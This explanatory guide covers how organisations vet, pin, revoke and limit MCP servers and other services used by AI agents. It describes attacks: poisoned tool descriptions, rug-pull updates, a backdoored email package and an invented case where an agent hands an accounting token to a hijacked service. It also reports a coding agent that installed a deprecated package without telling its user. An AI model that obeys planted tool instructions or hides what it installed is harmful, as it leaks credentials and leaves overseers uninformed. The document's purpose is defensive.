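Reputation can also fail to reflect harms that customers don't notice. Silverfort's skill sent out user details every time it ran, yet each run could have looked like use by a satisfied customer. A service that leaks supplier names might keep its customers for years.

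TraceRank could be slow to respond even after customers leave. Suppose PennyRate's customers discover a leak and all stop paying on the same day. Their old payments lose weight at the same rate, so the firm's share stays at 75% and PennyRate's score stays at 0.3. The score changes only when payments start to drop out of the period the registry counts. If that period is 90 days, as in Ramji and colleagues' main test, PennyRate could keep its full score for up to three months. A registry therefore needs to let a confirmed security report override the score immediately.

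### When reputation should count

Reputation is most useful for ranking services that have already passed the identity, screening and behaviour checks. If both Kestrel Rates and fx-lite pass, the importer could reasonably prefer the one that independent customers have used for a year, especially if it can phone one of those customers. Repeated use over time is better evidence than a burst of payments. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which buyers paid, rather than the amounts they paid, their best method ranked the buyer's next choice first 25.5% of the time. An attacker would also have to spread payments over many days to fake such a record.

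A good reputation should never be a reason to skip a check, lift a hold or give a service access to more data or money. PennyRate is on hold because nobody knows who owns it, and even a record of ten thousand payments wouldn't show who does.

Popularity can be a reason for extra checks, since a fault in a widely used service harms more people. A sudden rise in downloads or a set of suspected fake stars should also prompt a review. Hao He and colleagues helped the security company Socket add their fake-star detector to its product, where it raised alerts for 283 of about two million customer software inventories. At that rate, a registry could have a person review every alert.

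## Detecting changes and withdrawing a service

Suppose the importer has approved both Kestrel Rates and fx-lite. Either publisher can still change its service after the reviewers have approved it. The importer needs to notice such changes and stop its agents from using a service if it becomes harmful.

### Changes after approval

Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a service turns harmful after approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms. The publisher might replace a harmless tool description with a poisoned one, send requests to a different server, or add a backdoor behind an unchanged tool. It might also make many small changes, none of which looks alarming alone.

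The npm package postmark-mcp copied an official library that lets agents send email through the company Postmark. According to The Hacker News, a developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and added malicious code two days later, in version 1.0.16. Docker (2025) describes the backdoor as a single line that secretly copied outgoing emails to the attacker. Even a full review of an earlier version would not have found it. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, and its developer later deleted it.

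Harmful changes are harder to spot because most changes are harmless. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or remote address between versions, and 4.2% (370 of the 8,900) had moved a remote service to a different hostname under the same listing name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a move from a takeover. The risk falls on hosts that follow the latest version, since a host that keeps the approved address would still call the old server.

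About 41% of the servers had changed a description or destination while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these changes were reworded descriptions, but the changed servers had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, perhaps because careless maintenance leads to both. A registry could therefore use such changes as a simple trigger for a new review.

The census probably undercounts change, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

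### Pinning code and tool metadata

Pinning means fixing the exact version or content that was approved, so that any change needs new approval. It usually relies on a hash, a fingerprint of the content that changes if even one character does.

The importer can record fx-lite's approved version and package hash. npm doesn't let anyone alter a published version, whereas a GitHub branch can point to new code at any time. But packages often load other packages, and Endor Labs' *Return of PhantomRaven* describes malicious npm packages that kept their data-stealing code in dependencies hosted outside npm. An attacker can change that code without changing the main package or its hash, so the record has to cover everything fx-lite loads.

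A host can pin Kestrel's tool metadata too:

1. At approval, the host requests the list of tools. It stores each tool's full definition and a hash of it.
2. Whenever it fetches the list again, it recalculates the hashes.
3. If a hash differs, the host blocks that tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side.

The comparison should cover the raw text, including invisible characters. It should ignore the order of the tools, since some servers return the same list in a different order.

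*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends this kind of check because MCP ties the user's approval to a tool's name, which lets a server keep the name and replace everything else. In March, *MCP-38* reported that MCP clients did not alert users to changed definitions, so a company shouldn't assume that its host does.

Pinning creates work. More than a third of the servers with several versions in Kraishan's census had reworded their listing descriptions, and tool descriptions may change as often. If every rewording interrupts every user, people will soon approve changes without reading them. But the importer can't ignore rewording, because an attacker can poison a description just by changing its words. The importer would do better to have one reviewer check each change for the whole company. In the meantime, fx-lite's users can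 keep running the old version, but Kestrel's users may have to wait because Kestrel decides which version its server runs.

### What a pin can't hold still

Kestrel could start storing its customers' queries, or add 0.4% to every rate, without changing the tool's definition, so the hashes would still match. Pinning the server's address wouldn't help either, because the new code would run at the same address.

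If Kestrel offered hardware attestation, the importer could use it to detect new code. Otherwise the importer has to repeat its tests. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built a trial registry on Amazon's cloud service that retests any agent whose last test is more than seven days old. They backdated some records and confirmed that the registry flagged those agents as overdue. With weekly tests, a change made at a random moment goes untested for three and a half days on average, and the next test may still miss it. The importer would probably notice wrong rates sooner by checking a random sample of each day's real replies.

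### Docker's catalogue

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers a catalogue of MCP servers and has published how it handles updates. Each entry for a local server that Docker builds itself specifies one Git commit, an exact snapshot of the source code identified by a hash. Docker's software rejects any such entry without a valid commit. The finished package carries the same hash, so a user can check which source code Docker built it from.

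A permanent pin would also block security fixes, so Docker's software checks for newer commits every night and opens a separate update request for each server that has changed. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, then review the changes. If postmark-mcp had been in such a catalogue, the backdoor would have been one of the few changed lines they reviewed, where it should be easier to notice than in the whole program.

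The code under review can contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agent, so Docker isolates the agent as well. The agent works on a temporary, read-only copy of the code, has no direct internet access and never receives Docker's passwords. Only a report and a list of labels leave the container. This limits the damage a manipulated agent can do, but the agent could still falsely report that nothing is wrong.

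A critical finding blocks the update automatically. High and medium findings produce only a warning, and low ones pass. In one example, the agents rated 23 commits to Stripe's toolkit as a medium risk. When Docker described the system in December 2025, people were still reading all the reports, but Docker planned to eventually approve most updates automatically. The agents' mistakes would then matter much more. At the time of the description, the agents had found security flaws but no malicious code, so Docker had no real attack to judge them by.

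The catalogue also shows whether a server comes from a known publisher or the community. Docker reviews the code in both cases. The label helps users judge who is responsible for a server, but a known publisher can still release a bad update or lose control of an account.

### Deprecation and deletion

When an update does turn out to be harmful, a registry can withdraw it in several ways. Denbraver (2025), in *Package Deletion Policies*, describes three:

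- Deprecation leaves the package available but warns people against it.
- Yanking makes installers skip a version unless someone asks for that exact one.
- Deletion removes the package from the registry.

Yanking conflicts with pinning because a host requests exactly the version it has pinned. A host that has pinned version 2.3 of fx-lite, for example, would keep installing that version after a yank. Hosts should therefore check the status of a pinned version before each launch.

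Deleting a package can also do harm. In 2016, a developer deleted left-pad, an npm package of about a dozen lines on which thousands of projects depended. Projects across the internet stopped building, and npm had to restore the package. npm now lets publishers delete a package in its first 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.

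These rules protected from removal the outdated MCP servers that Glow Labs found coding agents installing. According to Help Net Security, the old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in one week, more than 600 times the download limit. npm itself removes malware, but Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow found no case of it removing a package for security flaws.

Deprecation works poorly on agents. npm drops a fully deprecated package from its search results, but the agents in Glow Labs' study mostly seem to have recalled package names from training data, so they may never have searched. In one session, the agent checked npm, read that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The study covered only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, so it doesn't measure how often agents choose one. Those sessions came from several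 coding products and involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Cohen sees four groups who could fix this:

- The makers of host applications could refuse deprecated servers, but users of any host that didn't would stay exposed.
- Model developers could update what their models know, which is expensive.
- The packages' owners could repair the flaws, the only fix that would protect people who keep using the old servers.
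- Security companies can already use hooks, which are checks that many hosts run before they carry out a command.

The importer could use a hook to block any package not on its approved list. It should also search its hosts' settings for old servers, because these servers don't appear in the dependency files that security software normally reads.

### The revocation chain

Deleting a listing doesn't stop an agent that already has the service's address from calling it. Under the MCP Registry's policy, maintainers set the listing's status to "deleted" but normally leave its metadata readable. This lets investigators look up where the service was, but a host that ignores the status can also find the address.

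Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* expects downstream registries to copy the MCP Registry's data about once an hour and recommends that they keep each entry's status up to date. It lets them decide whether to remove deleted entries, and some may be slow to do so. In four other registries, Li and Gao found listings that still linked to deleted code repositories.

In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the MCP Registry's GitHub page, someone who works on another package registry worried that a slow downstream copy could delay an urgent removal. The project replied that npm, PyPI and similar stores were responsible for removing malicious code, because the MCP Registry doesn't host any, but conceded that the registry probably needed some central control too. Such control would help with a server like Kestrel, which has no package for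 npm to remove. Package stores can also be slow to act. When Endor Labs reported on 88 malicious packages, 81 were still available on npm.

In an invented case, an intruder takes over Kestrel's server at 09:00 on a Monday. The intruder changes the rate tool so that it also requests an access token to the customer's accounting system, supposedly to match rates with invoices, and the importer's agent supplies one. Nobody at the importer notices because the host doesn't pin tool metadata. The hourly copying follows the official guidance, and the other delays are assumptions.

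| Link | What happens | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Another customer reports the strange request | Monday 15:00 | 6 hours |
| Decision | A registry maintainer confirms the report | Tuesday 15:00 | 24 hours |
| Registry status | The maintainer marks the listing "deleted" | Tuesday 15:05 | 5 minutes |
| Downstream copy | The importer's registry makes its hourly copy | Tuesday 16:00 | 55 minutes |
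| Host | The host loads its daily list of approved services | Wednesday 08:00 | 16 hours |
| Running session | A task that started before 08:00 ends | Wednesday 10:00 | 2 hours |
| Credentials | The importer cancels the accounting token | Wednesday 14:00 | 4 hours |

The process takes 53 hours. The decision is the slowest step, and the hourly copying accounts for less than 2% of the time. If the maintainer decided within an hour, the process would take 29 hours and the host's overnight wait would become the slowest step. But if nobody remembered the token and it remained valid for 90 days, that delay would be far longer than all the others.

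The importer can shorten the exposure by acting on the first report. If its staff saw the report at 15:00 on Monday, blocked Kestrel in the host and cancelled the token by 15:30, the exposure would last six and a half hours. Pinning the tool metadata would have prevented this theft, because the host would have blocked the tool when the new request for a token appeared.

An effective block must apply to tasks already running. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July 2026 version of MCP removed protocol-level sessions, but a host may still keep one tool list for a whole task. The new version also lets servers send hints about how long to cache the list, according to Apollo GraphQL's *Migrating from v1 to v2*. An intruder who controls Kestrel's server also controls those hints, so before every call the host should check whether it has blocked Kestrel.

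### Blocklists, status lists and short-lived certificates

The simplest way for a host to learn about withdrawals is to regularly download a blocklist of banned services. This works only for services that someone has already identified, and a banned publisher can return under a new name. Koi's *Glassworm Hits MCP 5th Wave with New Delivery Techniques* describes attackers whose new extensions appeared within weeks of each takedown. A blocklist should therefore include the publisher's known accounts, domains and signing keys. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader measure, in which a central authority can announce that an entire registry is compromised.

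Status lists show whether signed credentials, such as a registry's digital approval of Kestrel, have been revoked. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines the web standard for these lists. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long string of zeros and ones. A zero means the credential is valid, and the issuer changes it to a one to revoke the credential. The host downloads the whole list, checks its signature and looks up Kestrel's position.

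A list has room for at least 131,072 credentials and takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if few are revoked. The host downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't easily tell which credential the host is checking. A separate query for each service would show the issuer which services the importer uses. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, said in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) that privacy was its main reason for closing its service for checking the status of individual certificates.

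A third method is to issue approvals that expire quickly. Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* explains that revoking certificates "doesn't work very well". A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, even if revocation fails. But a website certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain, so a service whose managers turned dishonest could keep renewing it. To withdraw a misbehaving service this way, a registry has to issue its own short-lived approvals and refuse to renew them.

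| Method | How the host learns of a withdrawal | Longest delay after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | It finds the service on a list of banned ones | Until the next download |
| Status list | It finds a one at the credential's position | The greatest age of list it accepts |
| Short-lived approval | The approval expires without renewal | The approval's full lifetime |

AgentFacts, the signed descriptions of agents that Raskar and colleagues propose, combine status lists with credentials that last less than five minutes. They are meant to allow revocation in under a second, but a host would have to check the current status at every call to get that speed. A host that waited for the credential to expire could be up to five minutes late. The proposal leaves formal revocation procedures and dispute resolution to future work.

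Shorter lifetimes leave less time to recover from a failed renewal. *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available* (Ristić, 2026) estimates that a website trying once a day gets about 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate before it expires, but only about three for a six-day one. With five-minute credentials, every approval would expire during a ten-minute outage at the issuer.

Some systems can approve a service but can't yet withdraw the approval. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes software that checks signed approvals of MCP servers in production, but as of May, its checks for out-of-date and revoked approvals were still future work.

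### When the status service is unreachable

If a host can't get the current status, it can allow the call (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). Web browsers generally chose soft-fail because the status servers for website certificates were unreliable (Feisty Duck, *The Slow Death of OCSP*). But soft-fail lets an attacker who can block the status request keep using a revoked certificate (*How's Mozilla CRLite Going Now*, 2025). Hard-fail prevents this, but it lets an attacker stop all work by blocking the same request.

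The importer can store the last good list and set an age limit for each kind of task. For example, it might accept a list up to a day old for rate lookups that contain no company data, but only up to five minutes old for payments. Once the list is too old for a task, the agent should stop and tell a person. The host shouldn't depend directly on the official MCP Registry for this, because the registry doesn't guarantee availability.

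The web standard also lets a service pass on the signed status list itself. This helps during an outage, but a revoked service could keep handing out the last list that showed it as valid, so the host must check the list's date as well as its signature.

### Wrongful removal and appeals

Because a malware report can be wrong, anyone who copies such reports into a blocklist also needs to copy the withdrawals, or a package will stay blocked after its record is withdrawn. OSV's *MAL-2026-4387* (2026) labelled the npm package `@euqns/nudge-mcp` malicious on 22 May because its setup script contacted an unrelated web address. The database withdrew the record four days later without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the package was harmless.

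The web standard for status lists allows suspensions to be reversed, but not revocations. A registry could therefore suspend a service on fairly weak evidence, since a mistake would be easier to fix, and revoke its approval only after an investigation.

A simple calculation shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose *p* is the probability that a report is true, *L* the daily loss from leaving a malicious service available and *D* the daily loss from suspending an honest one. Suspension costs less on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

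*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*).

If a malicious Kestrel would cost its customers €9,500 a day and a wrongful suspension €500, the registry should suspend it even on a report with only slightly more than a 5% chance of being true. But a competitor could then get Kestrel suspended with a flimsy accusation. The registry should ask for evidence it can check, such as a saved reply from the service, and give less weight to people whose earlier reports were false.

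Kestrel should learn at once what the accusation is and how to answer it. To appeal a removal from the official MCP Registry, a publisher opens an issue on GitHub and explains why the server doesn't meet the criteria for removal. The registry's policy sets no deadline for deciding the appeal. A registry whose customers depend on its listings should set one, because an honest publisher may lose most of its customers while it waits for a decision.

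Less urgent withdrawals can allow more time. Kang and Wang's registry first marks an outdated agent as deprecated, and in their example its users get 30 days to move to another. The registry skips that period after a critical failure, such as a data breach.

### Warning users and replacing credentials

Withdrawing a service protects people from future calls to it but leaves past users unaware of what they may have lost. The official MCP Registry can't easily contact them, because anyone can read its data without an account. The importer therefore needs its own record of which agent called which service, when, and with what data.

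A useful notice gives the service's exact name, the affected versions and dates, what the service did, and what users should do. For postmark-mcp, it would name version 1.0.16, so people who had run only earlier versions would know this backdoor hadn't affected them. The registry should also send the notice to downstream registries and keep a private copy of the code or tool definitions, since a publisher may delete the evidence. Deleting a package doesn't remove it from users' machines, so the notice has to tell users to remove it themselves.

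After the attack on Kestrel, the importer would first block the service and then cancel the accounting token where it was issued. Deleting the token from the agent's settings wouldn't be enough, because the intruder would still have a copy. The importer should also replace its Kestrel API key and check the accounting system's logs for anything the intruder did with the token, such as creating a new user account. If fx-lite had been malicious instead, it could have read any password the program had access to. The importer would then have to replace them all from a clean machine and probably reinstall the infected one.

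The damage depends on what the stolen credential allowed. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that the most common ways of giving agents access to other systems expose highly privileged secrets. If several agents share one such secret, cancelling it stops them all, so staff may hesitate to cancel it. With a separate token for each service, the importer can cancel one without interrupting the rest.

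Some of what the intruder took can't be replaced. Suppliers won't change their names or bank accounts because of a breach at Kestrel, and a thief could use those details to send convincing false invoices. The importer should warn its suppliers and, for a while, confirm any change of bank details by phone.

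## Limiting what an agent may do with a listed service

The intruder at Kestrel got an accounting token because the importer's agent could hand one over. An organisation that runs agents should assume that a few bad services will pass every check, and decide in advance how much any one of them could take. It can keep its own list of services, block calls to all others, and limit what the agent does with those on the list.

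### Who proposes a service and who approves it

A private registry lists only the services that one organisation has chosen. At the importer, the accountant who needs exchange rates might propose fx-lite, and the IT manager would read the review and decide. The same person shouldn't both propose and approve a service, because someone with forty invoices waiting has a strong reason to approve it.

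Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) released its Agent Registry for general use on 31 August. A publisher submits a record that describes a service, and a curator approves or rejects it. Staff and agents searching the registry see only approved records. The registry can trigger checks when a record arrives, but the organisation has to build them. AWS acknowledges that curators currently have little information beyond what the publisher provides. Administrators can also turn on automatic approval, which AWS suggests for development environments, but using it in production would remove the main reason for having a private registry.

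In Google's Agent Registry, an employee with the editor role can register an outside server, and an administrator then gives a particular agent permission to call it. According to Google Cloud's *Register MCP servers*, the registry does not automatically inspect a server that someone registers by hand. The employee supplies the list of tools, including labels such as "read-only". If the employee copies those labels from the server, a rule that permits every tool labeled read-only relies on the publisher's honesty. It's safer to permit tools by name.

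A private registry published by the City of San Francisco has only 11 entries, for products from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Figma. Every entry gives its version as "latest", so the list restricts whose software an agent uses but not which version. A reviewer should ask why the Slack entry installs a package published under the MCP project's name instead of Slack's.

### Hiding a service and blocking it

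An AWS curator withdraws a service by marking its record as deprecated, which removes it from search results. This doesn't block calls from agents that already have the address, and neither does deletion from the official MCP Registry. *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry*, by Caylent, a consultancy that helped test the product, explains that the registry handles only discovery and that calls don't pass through it.

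The host application can block unapproved servers. Adobe's *Allow-listing trusted MCP servers* (2026) recommends a fixed list of approved servers in the application's settings, so that any other server stays unavailable regardless of the model's output. This works for both local packages and remote services, provided that employees can't edit the list.

A network gateway is a checkpoint that an agent's outgoing traffic must pass through. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* gives the order of its checks:

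1. The gateway intercepts the call, which carries the agent's own identity.
2. It checks whether a policy lets this agent reach this destination.
3. It looks up the destination in the registry. An unregistered address needs a policy of its own, and without a matching policy the gateway refuses the call.
4. Optional filters scan the content for planted instructions and sensitive data.
5. If everything passes, the gateway forwards the call.

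Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* demonstrates limits on individual tools, using a public statistics server with one permitted tool and one forbidden tool. It starts in a trial mode in which the gateway logs its decisions but blocks nothing, so a company is protected only after it switches to enforcement mode. In that mode, the gateway blocks the forbidden tool and the agent's answer is incomplete.

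The agent in the demonstration still tries to call the forbidden tool because the policy has to let it request the server's list of tools. A poisoned description of a forbidden tool could therefore still reach the model, unless a content filter caught it.

Gateways also have gaps in coverage. Google's gateway controls outgoing calls only for agents on two of its own platforms, so it wouldn't cover an agent on the accountant's laptop. A network gateway also can't inspect messages between a host and a local package such as fx-lite, which never leave the machine. And approving one address can give an agent access to many services. AWS's *Coinbase Bazaar via AgentCore Gateway* shows how to add Coinbase's catalogue as a single destination, which gives an agent more than 10,000 paid tools.

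Buyers need to separate what these products do now from what their makers have announced:

| | Available | In preview or announced |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Agent Registry | Approval states, search, audit trail | Built-in security assessments, different search results for different users, and registry decisions enforced on calls (all planned) |
| Google's Agent Registry | Registration and search since June, security scans of skills since November, blocking through Agent Gateway | Management across several projects (preview), support for Agentic Resource Discovery (announced in June) |

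Google promised support for Agentic Resource Discovery "in the coming months", but Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026) had not mentioned it as of 6 November. AWS customers can already block calls with a separate product, AgentCore Gateway, but they have to update its rules themselves to match the registry.

### Isolation and separate credentials

Isolation means running a package where it can't reach the rest of the machine, for example in a container with its own files. If fx-lite contained a password stealer, it would find no saved passwords there. Isolation also protects against malware that runs at launch, before any approval prompt appears. It doesn't stop fx-lite from returning a false rate or protect data that the agent sends to Kestrel.

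The agent also needs its own credentials, with fewer rights than the accountant's. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes policies that allow or deny each agent access to particular resources. It also describes a boundary that limits an agent regardless of what other permissions it inherits, though this was in preview when Google announced it. The importer could give its agent a token that reads invoices but can't change a supplier's bank details. The intruder at Kestrel then couldn't have used the stolen token to redirect a payment, but could still have read every invoice.

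An agent can't leak a credential it never receives. AWS's payment service, for instance, keeps the keys to the wallet provider out of the agent's code and issues a short-lived token for each payment.

### Network destinations and data

fx-lite needs to reach the central bank's feed and nothing else, so the importer can block its other connections. If a later version tried to upload files to an attacker's server, the upload would fail. But stolen data can also leave through a permitted destination. The email skill that added an attacker as a hidden recipient would have sent its copies through the company's normal email provider.

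Sending less data protects the importer even when the destination is approved. For a rate lookup, the host can reject any call that contains more than two currency codes and a date. This would stop the agent from sending whole invoices to a service that asks for them. Kestrel could still learn that the importer buys in yen and zloty, and roughly when, which might interest a competitor.

A fixed list of permitted fields protects sensitive data better than a filter that scans outgoing calls, because the list doesn't rely on software to detect which words are confidential. A filter may recognise a card number by its format, but a supplier's name looks like any other text.

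### Spending caps

Something other than the model should enforce a spending cap, because otherwise anyone who can mislead the model could get it to exceed the cap. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a preview service that works this way. A developer sets a budget and an expiry time for a payment session, and the service refuses any payment that would exceed the remaining budget. The account role that sets budgets can't make payments, so someone who steals an agent's payment credentials can't raise its cap.

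A session budget limits spending within each session, not across a day. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. If the agent's software opened a new session every hour, it could spend $2,400 a day. One call could also use the whole $100, because according to AWS's *SessionLimits*, the only amount a developer can set is the session's total. A company that wants per-call and daily caps has to add them elsewhere, for example in its host.

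Spending caps stop an agent that repeats a payment in a loop or a service that suddenly raises its price, but not a service that charges the normal price for a useless answer.

### Human approval and the "always allow" test

A person should approve the calls that could do serious or permanent damage, such as paying a new supplier or sending confidential files outside the company. This could stop an agent from paying a stranger after reading a poisoned description. It won't stop the agent from using a false exchange rate that looks normal to the approver.

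Approval also fails when it covers more than the person intended. OX Security tested this with Claude Code running Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a malicious MCP server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested and received sensitive files without another prompt to the user, including `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and API keys.

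Anthropic replied, in OX's summary, that this is the documented behaviour once a user has chosen "always allow". It added that the model's ability to detect malicious content is "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". A newer model might have refused the second request more often, but Anthropic's reply means that users shouldn't rely on that. The reply is reasonable as a description of the software, but a user looking at one harmless file could easily think the approval was only for that file.

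Hosts can limit each approval to one tool, one folder and one day, and prompt the user again for anything else. Isolating the server from `.env` would also have helped here, because the server couldn't have read the file whatever the user clicked.

### Three tiers of access

The importer doesn't have to set every limit separately for every service. It can sort services into tiers, with invented limits such as these:

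| Tier | Data the agent may send | Spending | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Made-up test data | None | Test calls from an isolated machine, with no results used in real work |
| Reviewed | Values that reveal little, such as currency codes and dates | $0.01 per call and $1 per day | Look up information |
| Contractually approved | The company data that the contract names | $1 per call and $50 per day | Also change records, with a person approving payments and changes to bank details |

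Kestrel Rates and fx-lite belong in the reviewed tier. PennyRate and invoice-fx are still on hold, so they stay in the unreviewed tier. To send Kestrel whole invoices, the importer would need a contract that says how long Kestrel may keep them and who pays after a breach. The contract would give the importer a claim against Kestrel, but it wouldn't stop an intruder, so the technical limits must still apply in the top tier.

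### The most a rate service could cost

Suppose PennyRate's owner comes forward, agrees to send proper invoices, and gets the service into the reviewed tier. If the agent makes *n* calls a day, with a per-call cap *c* and a daily cap *B*, and *d* days pass before anyone notices a problem, the maximum direct loss is

*d* × min(*nc*, *B*).

If PennyRate raised its price to the one-cent cap, forty lookups would cost 40 cents instead of four. If the agent also got stuck in a loop, the daily cap would stop it after 100 calls, at $1. Over 30 days the importer could lose at most $30. Without the daily cap, an agent making ten calls a second could spend $8,640 in a day at one cent per call.

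The importer also needs a cap on total spending from the wallet. With only a $1 daily cap on each service, an attacker with 50 listings in the reviewed tier could take $50 a day.

A false rate can cost far more than this. If PennyRate understated every rate by two per cent, the importer would record its €180,000 of furniture as costing €176,400. If it sets its shop prices at twice the recorded cost, it would undercharge customers by €7,200 on that one batch. The loss depends on how the importer uses the rate, but the spending caps limit only what it pays for the rate. They wouldn't catch the error, because PennyRate would have charged its usual four cents.

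The importer therefore needs to limit the total value of invoices the agent converts at unchecked rates. It might let the agent convert up to €20,000 of invoices before someone compares the rates with the central bank's. A two per cent error would then misstate costs by at most €400. The same rule could apply to other low-priced answers that lead to expensive decisions, such as a credit report on a new supplier.

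### What the limits cost

Software is a small part of the expense. According to Caylent, AWS charges nothing for the first 5,000 records a month. The larger burdens are reviewers' time and the wait before staff can use helpful services. A short list also makes the importer more dependent on each service, so it might keep fx-lite approved as a backup for Kestrel.

Strict enforcement can also stop legitimate work. In Google's demonstration, the enforcement mode blocks calls if the permission check itself fails, while the trial mode lets them through. Enforcement is safer for payments, but an outage in the permission system would also stop the agent's other outside calls.

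Approval prompts lose their value when there are too many. If the importer's agent asked before each of forty lookups, the accountant would probably stop reading after the first few or choose "always allow". A single prompt for the finished batch, showing the total and any unusual rates, would take less time and give the accountant something worth checking. Limits on data, network destinations and credentials don't interrupt anyone, so the importer can make those strict and reserve prompts for payments and changes to bank details.

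Staff may also bypass the approval process. If approval takes three weeks, somebody will install invoice-fx on a laptop and paste in an API key, and none of the company's limits will apply. AWS can automatically detect agents and MCP servers on its AgentCore services and plans to extend this to the rest of its cloud and to other companies' systems, but it wouldn't detect invoice-fx on that laptop.

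A quick decision does more to prevent this than a stricter rule. The importer could promise an answer within two days for services that need no company data and no money, and let staff try them with made-up data in the meantime. It should also read the gateway's log of refused calls. If ten people have tried to call the same currency service, the importer should review it or tell them which approved one to use.
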